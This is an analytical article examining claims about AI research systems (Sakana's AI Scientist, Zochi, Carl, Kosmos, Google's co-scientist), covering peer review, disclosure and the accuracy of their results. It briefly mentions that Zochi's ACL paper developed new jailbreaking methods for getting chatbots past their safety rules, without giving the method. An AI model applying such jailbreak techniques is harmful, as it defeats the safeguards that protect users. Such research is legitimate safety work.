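Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student would also get one paper in three accepted at such a workshop. Simple arithmetic supports her. If three papers each have an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one will get in 97% of the time, and the average is about two. An ordinary submitter would do no better than Sakana's one acceptance about 22% of the time. Three papers are therefore too few to show that the software is worse than the workshop's usual authors, and the result doesn't show that it is as good.

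Peer review is also inconsistent, as the two NeurIPS experiments with duplicate committees showed. The 2014 chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, ran the first on 10% of submissions. Their successors repeated it in 2021 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees' rate of disagreement was 25.9% in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

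The two committees disagreed on a quarter of papers, and most of their agreement was about papers to reject. Yamada and colleagues give counts for 764 papers from the 2021 experiment, excluding withdrawn papers. One committee accepted 206 of them. The other accepted 99 of those and rejected 107, slightly more than half. The process was still far from random, since the other committee would have accepted only about 53 of the 206 if it had chosen its acceptances at random.

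Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, attribute the disagreement to reviewers' subjectivity. If they are right, reviewers who read more carefully would still disagree, because they value different things in a paper.

Nobody has run this experiment at a workshop, where reviewers apply a lower standard. Different reviewers might have rejected Sakana's successful paper or accepted one of its other two. Sakana's researchers also judged that paper to be the only one of workshop standard, which makes pure luck less likely, though they were not neutral and may already have known the scores. The reviews are weaker evidence that the paper's result is correct. Reviewers are not expected to check the code, so the faults that Sakana found in it did not count against the paper.

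### The automated reviewer in *Nature*

*Nature* published *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* in March 2026. The paper covers both versions of The AI Scientist and adds a new automated reviewer. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five separate reviews of a paper under NeurIPS guidelines. It then acts as area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the other reviewers' reports and makes a decision.

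Sakana AI wrote in its announcement of the *Nature* paper that this reviewer "matches human performance". The team had compared the reviewer's decisions with ICLR's real ones. ICLR has no experiment in which two committees review the same papers, so the team took the human figure from NeurIPS 2021, grading one committee's decisions against the other's. The two 66% scores therefore come from different papers at different conferences, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge. In the announcement, Sakana AI quoted a higher figure for the machine, 69%, which comes from papers that o4-mini may have seen in training.

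Sakana also reported that the reviewer beat humans on another measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that were right with the share of good papers it accepted. The machine scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers, and the human committee scored 0.49. But F1 scores tend to be higher when more of the test papers are acceptable, and ICLR had accepted about 44% of the test papers, compared with 27% at NeurIPS. A program that accepted every paper in the ICLR set would also have beaten the humans, with a score of 0.61. Yamada and colleagues concede that the difference between the two sets of papers could explain the machine's lead.

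The reviewer's strictness depends heavily on its prompt. In one of the team's tests, adding an instruction to reject papers when uncertain cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% of rejected papers but raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41% of accepted papers, so balanced accuracy hardly changed. With its standard prompt, the reviewer rejected all three of Sakana's workshop submissions. After the team adapted the prompt to a workshop's standards, it passed only the paper that human reviewers had passed. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only three papers and came after the prompt was changed.

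*The Little Scientist* (2026) raises a different objection to Sakana's design: a language model used as a reviewer shares the biases of the model that wrote the paper. Testing the reviewer on conference papers written by people cannot reveal this problem. Sakana's reviewer also sees only the finished text, so it would have been no more likely than the workshop's reviewers to find the overlapping data.

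Machine reviewing has improved since. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that newer AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors who did not know which reviews were machine-written preferred the AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts on five of seven criteria. These studies compare the quality of written reviews, so they don't settle whether Sakana's older reviewer gives reliable scores. Outsiders have not tested Sakana's claim that this reviewer matches human performance, and Sakana's own data support only equal average accuracy on human-written papers.

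### Do better models write better papers?

In the *Nature* paper, Sakana's team uses the automated reviewer mainly to compare language models. The team had The AI Scientist write papers with models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and used the reviewer to score the papers. Papers from newer models scored higher. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.517), although each plotted score is the average of only three or six papers. On average, papers from the most recent models came close to the score the team considers borderline for a workshop. Scores also rose when the software could run more experiments per paper.

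Yamada and colleagues call this a "clear trend" in *Nature*, while Sakana calls it a "clear scaling law" in its announcement. In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula that predicts performance from a measured quantity, such as the amount of computing used in training. A model's release date is a much rougher indicator of its ability. The Vector Institute in Toronto, where the paper's co-author Jeff Clune is a faculty member, went further in July 2026, writing of a "scaling law for scientific quality". The rising scores come from one automated reviewer, and nobody has checked with human graders whether the science improved at the same rate.

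Sakana has since tested a successor system with newer models, in 70 runs on five research tasks (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026, *The Agentic Scientist*). The more recent models again tended to get higher scores, more clearly among Anthropic's models than among OpenAI's. The scores also correlated moderately (0.44) with how well the software's method performed on its task, so they do seem to reflect something real. But Lange and colleagues describe the reviewer's score as a proxy for how reviewers would see a paper, not as proof that the science is correct. Better models very plausibly write better papers, but the claim of a scaling law remains untested.

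Scientific American reported that outside scientists were lukewarm about the *Nature* paper. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, saw no "real novelty" in the approach. Clune himself described the software's papers as "okay but not great", with some creative ideas and weak execution. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expected AI-written papers to make the strain on peer review much worse.

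The software's clearest advantage was speed. Clune estimated that it takes up to 15 hours and costs around $140 to produce a paper, whereas Schneider thought a graduate student might need a whole semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. But that price excludes discarded work. If each of the 30 experimental attempts behind the three submissions had cost $140, the one acceptable paper would have cost about $4,200, not counting anyone's time.

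Sakana next had a paper accepted at a main conference, ALIFE 2026, which covers artificial life. This time the company submitted a single paper and presented it as the work of human researchers using its software as a tool. People chose the topic, a way of training neural networks without the standard method, and set the rules for a valid solution. Before submission, they checked the code and every reference and added statistical tests. They also inserted 664 words into the software's draft and deleted 405. They changed the draft's claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that it "performs on par".

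## How much of Zochi's accepted conference paper was the machine's own work?

Sakana presented its ALIFE paper as the work of people who had used its software as a tool. In 2025 another company, Intology, credited its AI scientist, Zochi, with nearly all of the research for a conference paper that names two people as its authors.

In March 2025, Intology announced that ICLR workshops had accepted two of Zochi's papers. In May, it wrote that Zochi had become the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a top-tier conference, and called Zochi "the first PhD-level agent". The conference was the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for research on how computers process human language. Anyone can check whether ACL accepted the paper, but the evidence that Zochi worked independently comes almost entirely from Intology.

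### The workshop papers

The first workshop paper has a single named author, Andy Zhou, one of the two people who built Zochi. Zhou (2025), in *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models*, proposes CS-ReFT, a method for adapting a language model to several tasks at once. Training a model for one task can make it worse at another. CS-ReFT leaves the model itself unchanged and adds small corrections to its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. Each skill has its own correction, which acts along only a few directions in the space of possible hidden states. A small extra network, the router, selects which corrections to apply to each input.

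Zhou tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. The benchmark, AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge whether an answer is better than a reference answer. The adapted model won 93.94% of these comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger OpenAI model, won 86.30%, and LoReFT, the best earlier method of the same type, won 85.60%. According to *AI-authored papers*, a forum post from the time, the workshop's reviewers gave the paper scores of 7, 6 and 7. These scores are slightly higher than those of Sakana's workshop paper, but that paper had different reviewers and was submitted to a different workshop.

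Zhou attributes the gain to keeping the skills apart, but the paper does not test this explanation. It reports one overall score on one benchmark, so readers cannot tell whether learning one skill still damages another. CS-ReFT also trains about two and a half times as many parameters as LoReFT (0.0098% of the model's total, against 0.0039%). Zhou did not run LoReFT at the larger size or CS-ReFT without its router, which could have helped show where the gain came from.

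The paper's equations also don't guarantee the separation. The directions within each correction must have length 1 and be at right angles to one another, but the directions of two different skills don't have to be at right angles. Suppose one skill's correction acts along the direction (1, 0) and another's along (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, so both are allowed, but a step of size 1 for the second skill also moves the hidden state by 0.6 along the first skill's direction. The router can prevent this by switching one correction off, but then the separation comes from the router rather than the geometry. The reported scores may still be right, and workshop papers often leave such questions open.

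The method in Zochi's paper trains only 0.0098% of a language model's parameters, but the whole model still has to run. A post on the forum LessWrong, *An "AI researcher" has written a paper on optimizing AI architecture*, overstated the result by crediting Zochi with making a language model more efficient by several orders of magnitude. The poster also said, without giving a source, that people had given Zochi feedback during the work and had edited the paper.

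Zochi's second workshop paper, first titled *Siege* and later *Tempest*, is about getting chatbots to break their safety rules. Intology developed it into the ACL paper.

### Carl and the undisclosed submissions

Earlier in the month of Intology's announcement, on 3 March 2025, a new company called the Autoscience Institute had announced that its system Carl was the first AI to write research papers that passed double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which takes very short papers, had accepted its work. Carl had three of its four submissions accepted, with what Undark (2026) describes as "varying levels of human input".

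According to AI News (2025), people told Autoscience's Carl to continue or stop at certain points, corrected and formatted the references, and copied text by hand from models that Carl could not access through software. For its first paper, they also helped write the related work section and polished the language. Autoscience maintains that the stop and continue signals did not affect the content of the research. But a person who stops weak projects helps decide which results remain, much as Sakana's researchers did when they discarded failed attempts.

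Autoscience staff also reviewed every line of Carl's code and reran the experiments, and researchers from universities including MIT and Stanford checked the work at a hackathon. These checks are useful, but the hackathon was part of the company's own preparation for submission, so the researchers were invited experts, not independent evaluators. The evidence supports a narrower claim about Carl, that reviewers for a track with low acceptance standards accepted papers a machine had largely produced. People directed the projects and wrote part of at least one paper.

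In April Autoscience announced a stronger result, a full-length paper that an improved Carl had written for an ICLR workshop. The paper is about predicting from a model's early internal signals whether it will refuse a request. The company said that this time people had edited only the citations and formatting. Buntz (2025) reports in R&D World that Autoscience also compared its three acceptances in four with Sakana's one in three. That comparison is weak because the papers were so few and the venues so different.

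By then academics were accusing Autoscience and Intology of using peer review for publicity. Reviewers volunteer their time to help colleagues and keep the field's literature sound. A company that sends them machine-written papers without saying so gets its product evaluated for free without their consent. Sakana had permission from the conference and the workshop, and reviewers could decline to take part.

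Under Sakana's arrangement, reviewers knew only that some submissions were machine-written, so they could consent without knowing which ones. This largely answers an argument the companies could make, that a fair test has to hide a machine's authorship because reviewers who know about it may judge the paper differently.

A better defence is that the burden was tiny, since Carl's first four submissions and Zochi's two would have needed about eighteen reviews, at three each. The critics' stronger worry was about what would happen if others followed. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its own staff can read. Such a company could easily send reviewers work that none of its employees had read carefully.

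Autoscience replied that legitimate results belong in the public record whatever their origin, but readers should be able to tell machine work from human work. It withdrew Carl's first papers from the workshops until organisers had settled on rules, and said it would propose a dedicated workshop for such research. By then, the reviewers had already done the work. Cowan openly said the company wanted reviews because they build "credibility for the automated research scientists we're building". Buntz (2026), in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, reports that the company still calls Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research.

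*AI-authored papers* gives a second-hand account of Intology's reply. The company agreed that an AI system should not be an author and was discussing with the workshops whether and how to present the results. At least one paper kept its place. ICLR's programme lists Zhou and Arel's *TEMPEST*, the renamed chatbot paper, as a workshop poster. In May, Intology wrote that its earlier systems had "published workshop papers at ICLR 2025", implying more than one.

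Intology named people as the papers' authors when it dealt with the conference. This made the papers look like ordinary submissions, whose authors may use whatever tools they like and are responsible for the result. That is a reasonable position, but it is hard to reconcile with Intology's public announcements, where it named Zochi as the scientist.

Conferences have since tightened their rules. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must state how they used AI. He conceded that organisers usually cannot detect undisclosed AI use.

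### Who did what for the ACL paper

ACL is a much harder test than a workshop. ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2025) reports that the main conference accepted 1,699 of 8,360 submissions, or 20.3%. At least three reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair then weighs their reports in a meta-review. The authors decide whether to put the reviewed paper forward for ACL, and the conference's chairs make the final choice. Intology says its paper received a meta-review score of 4, placing it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

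The table divides the work as Intology describes it in the May announcement and in the paper's acknowledgements.

| Stage | Zochi's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Research area | None | Chose "novel jailbreaking methods", meaning new ways to get past a chatbot's safety rules |
| Question and method | Picked a direction within that area and designed the method | None reported |
| Code and experiments | Wrote the code and ran every experiment | Checked all results and code in several rounds |
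| Text | Wrote the paper | Fixed writing and formatting errors and made the final edits |
| Figures | None reported | Made them |
| Decision to submit | None | Judged this paper worth submitting |
| Replies to reviewers | None | Wrote all of them |

If the account is accurate, Zochi did the larger and more creative part of the research. A student who chose the question, invented the method, wrote the code, ran the tests and drafted the paper would normally be its first author, even if a supervisor had chosen the field and checked the results.

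Intology wrote that Zochi had independently passed peer review, but people decided to submit the paper and answered the reviewers "without the involvement of our system". Area chairs normally see the authors' replies before they write a meta-review, so the score of 4 reflects both Zochi's paper and the experts' defence of it. Outsiders cannot tell how much the defence mattered. It may have made no difference because the reviewers already liked the paper, or it may have resolved a doubt that would have led to rejection.

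Intology also wrote that the current Zochi works "without human involvement except during manuscript preparation". But people checked the results and the code, which is not manuscript preparation and could be the most important thing they did. Sakana's researchers found the overlap between training and test data only when they examined the code of their accepted paper. If someone had spotted such a fault before submission and sent the system back to correct it, the paper would have been much stronger, and every experiment in it would still have been the machine's work. Intology does not report what its checks found or whether Zochi had to repeat anything because of them.

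The size of the edits is also unknown. Intology calls them minor but, unlike Sakana with its ALIFE paper, has given no word count.

The acknowledgements give only a rough account of who did what. *Tempest* (2025), which names Andy Zhou and Ron Arel as its authors, credits Zochi with the "hypothesis, ideation, experimentation, and writing" and people with checks, final edits and the diagram. The CS-ReFT workshop paper carries exactly the same statement. Yet Intology describes the version of Zochi behind *Tempest*, the ACL paper, as a substantial advance on the one that wrote the workshop papers, partly because it was more autonomous. The shared statement therefore cannot be a close record of how either paper was produced. It also leaves out the replies to reviewers.

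According to Intology, people gave Zochi only the research area, and the system did everything else. But the ACL paper extends the workshop paper, and the two success rates that Intology highlighted in May had already appeared in the March version. Intology says that Zochi improved the design and ran more thorough experiments for ACL. It does not say who chose this project for the extra work.

### What the acceptance proves

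ACL did accept the paper claimed to be largely Zochi's work. *Zochi (Intology)*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI research systems, rates the acceptance as the strongest outside validation of any system listed there. It is better evidence of quality than Sakana's workshop result, because an average submission has about a one in five chance of acceptance at ACL, far lower than at Sakana's workshop.

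Intology also says that it submitted only one paper, which rules out submitting many and announcing only the successes, but it may still have chosen that paper from several that Zochi wrote. The company says it "deemed this particular contribution valuable enough" to submit, which suggests that there were others. Intology has not published how many projects Zochi started, how many failed or how many papers Zochi finished. The acceptance is impressive if this was the only paper, but if Intology's staff picked it as the best of fifty, it shows that Zochi can sometimes produce a good paper and also reflects the staff's ability to recognise one.

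Even on the more generous assumption about how much of the work Zochi did, one paper is weak evidence that it is a "PhD-level agent". Intology points out that most doctoral students in computer science need several years to publish at such a conference, but those students also have to do it more than once, usually on different questions. Conference committees also often disagree about which papers to accept.

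No outsider has published a check of whether Zochi worked independently. By Intology's own description, people contributed after naming the topic. It is still plausible that the system chose the question, devised the method, ran the experiments and wrote the draft without help, and other systems had by then done each of these things at a lower standard. The ACL reviewers could not have checked this, since they were judging a finished text.

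Outsiders would now struggle to check how much of the paper was Zochi's own work. According to *Zochi (Intology)* (2026), the company has released code and a technical report for an earlier version of the system, along with the papers and their benchmark code, but the current version is not fully open. The entry mentions no logs of the runs behind the ACL paper. It gives Zochi full marks for autonomy because autonomous discovery is the "stated design target", but that reflects Intology's aims rather than what the system did. Intology's planned public release would not have settled the question either, because the company intended to release an assistant that works alongside researchers first and add the end-to-end system later.

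No outsider appears to have rerun Zochi. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) applied the published method to newer chatbots. This tested the paper's content, and the results would have been the same if Zhou and Arel had invented the method themselves. To check how much of the work Zochi did, an outsider would need a record of every instruction people gave it, a list of the projects Intology abandoned, and Zochi's first complete draft to compare with the submitted version.

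## Did Kosmos do six months of research in a day?

Intology has published little about how Zochi's accepted paper came about. Edison Scientific, which FutureHouse spun off in November 2025, has been more open about its AI scientist, Kosmos. Every statement in a Kosmos report links to the analysis code or published paper behind it. Kosmos is the successor to an earlier FutureHouse system called Robin. At launch, Edison said that test users estimated Kosmos does in one day what would take them six months, and that 79.4% of its conclusions were accurate.

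### What a $200 run does

A person gives Kosmos a research question and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes. The software then works in cycles of up to ten tasks, with a separate agent for each task. Some agents analyse the data and others search the literature. The software adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which Edison calls a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so earlier systems tended to lose track of what they were doing after a modest number of steps.

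According to the technical paper by Rodriques, Hinks and their co-authors, a run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, involving 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. The output usually describes three or four discoveries, with about 25 claims for each.

Edison charged $200 per run at launch, which it called a heavy discount, and gave academics some free use. A useful answer can cost more, because Rodriques and Hinks warn in the announcement that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes" and say they often run it several times on the same question. The price also doesn't cover the work of collecting and cleaning the data, and Edison's collaborators got the best results from data that people had already labelled and normalised.

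### Seven scientists' estimate

The six-month figure comes from a survey of seven scientists. Each supplied a research question, and Edison ran Kosmos and sent back the results. The scientists then estimated how much calendar time their laboratory would usually need to produce similar findings without AI tools if it had received the data on 1 January, and how many full-time employees would work on the project. Their average time estimate for a 20-cycle run was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49.

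The paper does not explain whether the answers about staff went into that average. This matters because six calendar months on a project can amount to less than six months of work if the researcher is also teaching and running two other projects, or to twelve if two people work on it full-time. The announcement presents the result as six months of work by one doctoral or postdoctoral scientist.

The seven scientists were Edison's collaborators. Even if they had been a random sample of scientists, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 8.4 months. The paper lists ten of its own authors, including Hinks, as evaluators of Kosmos's output, but does not specify which of them answered the survey. The seven could also see the findings when they guessed how long the work would take. That could bias their answers in either direction, since a known result can look easy to reach and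 people often underestimate how long their own projects take.

Edison also had the scientists evaluate results from shorter runs, without telling them how long each run had been. Their estimates of how long the work would take a person roughly doubled between 5 and 20 cycles, which Edison described as linear growth. But a straight line through those two points implies that Kosmos had done about two months of work before its first cycle. The estimates may therefore partly reflect how long the scientists think any respectable finding takes. Rodriques and Hinks expect that much longer runs could become less valuable, because the software is more likely to follow spurious correlations.

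### Counting papers and analyses

Rodriques and Hinks write that they were very sceptical when they first saw the survey result. They defend it with a separate estimate Edison made from the amount of work in a run. This estimate assumes that a scientist takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis, and works 174 hours a month. Reading 1,500 papers would take 375 hours and doing 166 analyses would take 332, for a total of 707 hours, or 4.1 months.

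The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Hours | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 707 | 4.1 |
| A paper takes 5 minutes | 457 | 2.6 |
| A paper takes an hour | 1,832 | 10.5 |
| A scientist would read only 150 of the papers | 370 | 2.1 |
| An analysis takes half an hour | 458 | 2.6 |
| An analysis takes 4 hours | 1,039 | 6.0 |
| Only the tasks behind the final claims count | 105 | 0.6 |

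The last row uses Edison's figure of eight or nine tasks per reported discovery, which means a run's final claims rest on roughly 30 of its 202 tasks. If those 30 take an average amount of time, a person could do them in less than three weeks. This underestimates the time saved, because no scientist goes straight to the right 30 tasks, and a failed analysis can usefully rule something out. But 4.1 months is too high if an expert would have skipped many of the other tasks.

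The deeper problem is that this method measures effort but not whether the effort was worthwhile. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, recall that when users asked the launch version whether they could take two Claritins, a common allergy tablet, in one day, it used patents and clinical trials to build a complex model of how the body processes the drug. By Edison's method, such a run could count as months of work, although a pharmacist could have answered the question in a minute.

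Rodriques and Hinks took the two-hour figure from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. They also argue that the six-month result shows METR's approach is too simple, since METR put the limit for GPT-5, a leading model at the time, at about four hours. The two findings don't really conflict, because a Kosmos run consists of a couple of hundred short tasks, many done in parallel, and each is within the range that METR measured.

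### Discoveries that people had already made

Edison's third argument is that Kosmos repeated three findings that had each taken human researchers about four months. This is the best of the three arguments because it is based on work that people actually did. But Rodriques and Hinks concede that they do not know how much of that time the researchers spent on each finding.

Edison announced seven discoveries in all, and its team was candid about how they relate to earlier work.

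| Subject | Main finding | Earlier human work |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains | Cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Same finding, unpublished at the time |
| Solar cells | Humidity during heating matters most | Same finding, in a preprint newer than the models' training data |
| Wiring of neurons | Connections follow the same statistical pattern across species | Same finding, in a preprint the models may have seen in training |
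| Heart scarring | High blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce it | Evidence in mice and a known correlation in people |
| Type 2 diabetes | How one genetic variant may lower the risk | Studies linking the gene involved to insulin |
| Alzheimer's disease | A way to estimate when a process in neurons starts to fail | A common statistical method, apparently new in this use |
| Ageing neurons | Vulnerable neurons make less of the proteins that keep an "eat me" signal hidden | None by the researchers who collected the data |

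The announcement and the technical paper both count the last four as novel contributions. A more detailed list in the paper describes the heart and diabetes results as new support for existing discoveries and the Alzheimer's result as a new method, leaving one of the four as a discovery that human researchers had not made.

Some of the repetitions closely matched the original findings. In the mouse study, nine of the fifteen most affected substances that Kosmos identified were also on the human team's list, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical. For the neuron study, Edison reran Kosmos with models trained before the preprint appeared and got the same main results.

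Kosmos began with data that people had collected and questions they had already narrowed down. The instructions for the mouse study stated that the treatment protected the brain only when the animals cooled, which the human team had needed experiments to establish. Somebody had evidently caught Kosmos miscalculating one measure of solar-cell performance in an earlier run, because the instructions for that study warned of the error and told it to use the researchers' values instead. In the Alzheimer's study, Edison's team compared reports from cycles 8 and 35 of a long run and preferred the earlier one. People then wrote new titles and summaries for that report's discoveries, and the software produced the final report from those.

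A user also has to check the output. Edison assumes that a person takes two hours to repeat an analysis. At that rate, repeating the 24 to 36 tasks behind a run's claims would take 48 to 72 hours, or between one and two working weeks. According to the technical paper, experts need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries.

The time claim is untested. No outsider appears to have given a human team the same data and question as Kosmos and timed both. Edison's evidence makes it plausible that some runs save a specialist weeks or months of analysis when the data are ready and the question is well chosen. That evidence does not justify the claim on FutureHouse's website that a day of its AI scientist "can accomplish what human scientists accomplish in 6 months". FutureHouse does not say there that this was an estimate by test users.

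### Accurate statements and wrong conclusions

For the accuracy study, Edison took 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative and asked expert scientists to judge each one as supported or refuted. The experts supported 79.4%. The rates differed by type of statement, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

- data analysis: 47 of 55 supported (85.5%)
- literature: 23 of 28 supported (82.1%)
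- interpretation, where Kosmos combined results or explained their meaning: 11 of 19 supported (57.9%)

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

The method had strengths. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, and they had to test claims about data with their own analyses. One expert found that the software had mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a weak correlation look very strong.

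Other rules were more lenient. Experts could mark a claim about the literature as supported if part of it was right and the rest inconclusive. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, Edison clarified it and asked for a definite answer. When judging interpretations, the experts had to assume that the results Kosmos started from were correct, so an interpretation could count as accurate even if it followed from a faulty analysis.

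Edison announced that 79.4% of Kosmos's conclusions are accurate, but the study measured the accuracy of individual statements. A report can contain mostly true statements and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose a report with ten statements concludes that a drug protects mice from strokes. Eight statements are correct and cover details such as the number of mice, their ages and the results of earlier studies. The ninth, that the treated mice had smaller brain injuries, is false because the analysis swapped the labels of the treated and untreated groups. The tenth is the conclusion, which is also false because it depends on the ninth. The report is 80% accurate even though the drug actually makes strokes worse.

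A conclusion that depends on several statements is also less likely to be right than any one of them. For example, a conclusion might require three statements about data, one about the literature and one interpretation to be true. At the rates Edison measured, and if errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.855³ × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 30%. The chance can be higher when separate lines of evidence support the conclusion, and lower when one early mistake affects everything that follows.

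In Edison's heart study, Kosmos's analysis was sound, but its explanation was doubtful. Kosmos and a human team each identified 32 proteins that might influence scarring, and 31 were the same. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting a binding site, but current databases show no predicted site there. Edison's team reported this error itself. It also attributed the low score for interpretations to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

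### An outside test in radiation biology

Later in November 2025, Nusrat and Nusrat published *When AI Does Science*, which tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public data on how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They reconstructed each analysis and compared the result with a null model, which shows the results to expect by chance. To do this, they replaced the genes Kosmos had picked with random ones thousands of times and counted how often the random genes did at least as well.

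The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-damage genes before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that switches on protective genes. In the four cell lines with complete data, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.40). Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% produced a correlation at least as strong in either direction. Nusrat and Nusrat classify the hypothesis as false, but four cell lines are too few to refute it. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, two of which give a perfect positive or negative correlation. If every ranking is equally likely, a perfect correlation occurs by chance about 8% of the time, so even a perfect correlation would not have met the usual 5% threshold. A fair criticism is that Kosmos presented a finding its data could not support.

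The second hypothesis named two genes whose activity before irradiation would predict how strongly 16 breast cancer cell lines responded. For the gene OGT, the correlation was only 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes correlated at least as strongly. For CDO1 it was 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat consider CDO1 a well-supported discovery, and a surprising one because researchers do not usually associate the gene with radiation.

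That verdict is probably too generous. About 39 in every 10,000 genes did as well as CDO1, so software that searched the dataset for strong correlations would probably find a gene like it. The test used data that Kosmos had already analysed, a limitation Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge. CDO1 is a good candidate for a follow-up study, but only new data can show whether the pattern holds generally.

The third hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In 61.3% of comparisons between two patients, the 12-gene score correctly predicted whose cancer would return first, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1.7% of random 12-gene sets did as well. On a second measure, the size of the difference in risk, 37% of random sets did as well, so Nusrat and Nusrat judged the result uncertain. The second measure is hard to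 interpret because it depends on how widely each score varies between patients, and Nusrat and Nusrat do not mention putting the scores on a common scale. They also note that many random gene sets can predict cancer outcomes because the activity of those genes partly reflects how fast the cells are dividing.

Nusrat and Nusrat judged one hypothesis well supported, one uncertain and one false. Three cases are too few to overturn Edison's figure. If 79.4% of Kosmos's hypotheses were right, a test of three would still support one or none about 11% of the time. Nusrat and Nusrat also don't explain how they chose the three. But they tested the main ideas in Kosmos's reports, which a user would act on, and those held up less well than the average statement in Edison's study.

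### Later versions and later claims

Outside tests from 2026 are scarce, and the most relevant one did not include Kosmos. In a post published by Anthropic, Luebbert says her team asked six AI systems, including another Edison agent, Edison Analysis, to retrieve sets of virus sequences from a public database. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3% across the systems. With a purpose-built retrieval tool, every agent scored above 90%. The launch version of Kosmos could not fetch public datasets by itself, so retrieval errors matter more for agents that assemble their own data.

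Edison does not appear to have published a reply to Nusrat and Nusrat. By May 2026 it was calling the launch version "Legacy Kosmos" and had replaced it with an agent that writes its own code and discusses the work with users as it goes. White and colleagues write that groups from Stanford, MIT and other institutions helped to validate that Kosmos can propose and test hypotheses at the level of experts. The developer organised this check too. The launch figures and the findings of the radiation study may not apply to the new version.

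No outsider has repeated the statement-by-statement study, so the 79.4% figure has not been independently tested. Edison's own data support the narrower claim that, in three reports, about four-fifths of the individual statements and a little under three-fifths of the interpretations were right.

The Milken Institute's 2026 speaker biography, *Samuel Rodriques*, credits Kosmos with more than 10,000 "novel scientific findings" since its launch. But Edison's technical paper acknowledges that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. Unless experts have checked each finding, the total is a count of the software's output, including an unknown share of errors and already known results.

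## Were the findings of Google's co-scientist, Robin and A-Lab new?

When Edison Scientific announced Kosmos, it said that three of Kosmos's seven discoveries repeated human work. The novelty of three other announced findings was more contested. Google's AI co-scientist explained how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria, FutureHouse's Robin proposed using a glaucoma drug to treat another eye disease, and A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported 41 new materials.

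### A two-day answer to a ten-year question

Google announced its co-scientist in February 2025. The system proposes hypotheses and plans experiments, and people do the laboratory work. A scientist types in a goal, and several agents built on Google's language model Gemini work on it. Some search the literature and draft hypotheses, while others criticise them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, the type of score used to rank chess players. The system then rewrites the strongest hypotheses and repeats the comparisons.

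The best-known test of Google's co-scientist came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London, who study how bacteria exchange genes. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a shell that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can build their own shells but need a phage's tail to get into another cell. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so finding the same cf-PICIs in different species was puzzling. The Imperial team's experiments showed that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages, which lets them enter many kinds of bacteria.

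The Imperial College London team had not published its gene-transfer result when Google asked it to try co-scientist. According to the college's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years and deliberately chose a question it had already explored. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's result. A BBC story quoted on Slashdot said that the system took two days to answer and that the hypothesis "had not been published anywhere else".

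The system is unlikely to have seen the result itself. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team was keeping it secret because of a pending patent, and that the models received only Costa's research question, introduction and reference list.

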